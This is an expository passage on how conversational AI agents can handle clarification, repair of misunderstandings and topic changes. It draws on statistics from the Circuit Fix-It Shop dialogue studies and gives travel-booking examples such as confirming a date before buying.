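The human way of clarifying a remark, which is to repeat the doubtful part as a question, works well for an agent. It shows exactly what is in doubt and makes it easy to confirm or correct. A voice agent that has heard "no, the 15th" over background noise can ask "The 15th?" before it buys anything. In text, the agent can add the question mark that a hurried user might leave out. The user's answer gives the agent positive evidence of what they want, which silence does not.

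Repair, or correcting a misunderstanding, also follows a familiar pattern. When a diagnosis in the Circuit Fix-It Shop seemed wrong, the computer or the student often went back to check how the circuit was behaving. These returns made up 39% of the moves out of diagnosis when the student led and 19% when the computer led. An agent can support this by returning to the last point the user accepted. If the user agreed to the destination but not the date, it should reopen only the date. It also has to show that corrections work, since people who expect a machine to ignore them may stop correcting it.

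Signalling a change of topic matters even more between a person and a machine than between two people, because the person and the machine may have lost track of each other's progress. Only a third of the conversations led by students followed the expected order of stages, compared with 64% of those led by the computer. An agent therefore can't assume that the user's next remark belongs to the next step of its plan. It should also mark its own changes of topic clearly. The most important is the change from discussing a purchase to making it. A human travel agent might say "Right, I'll book that now" and then wait a moment for the client to object.
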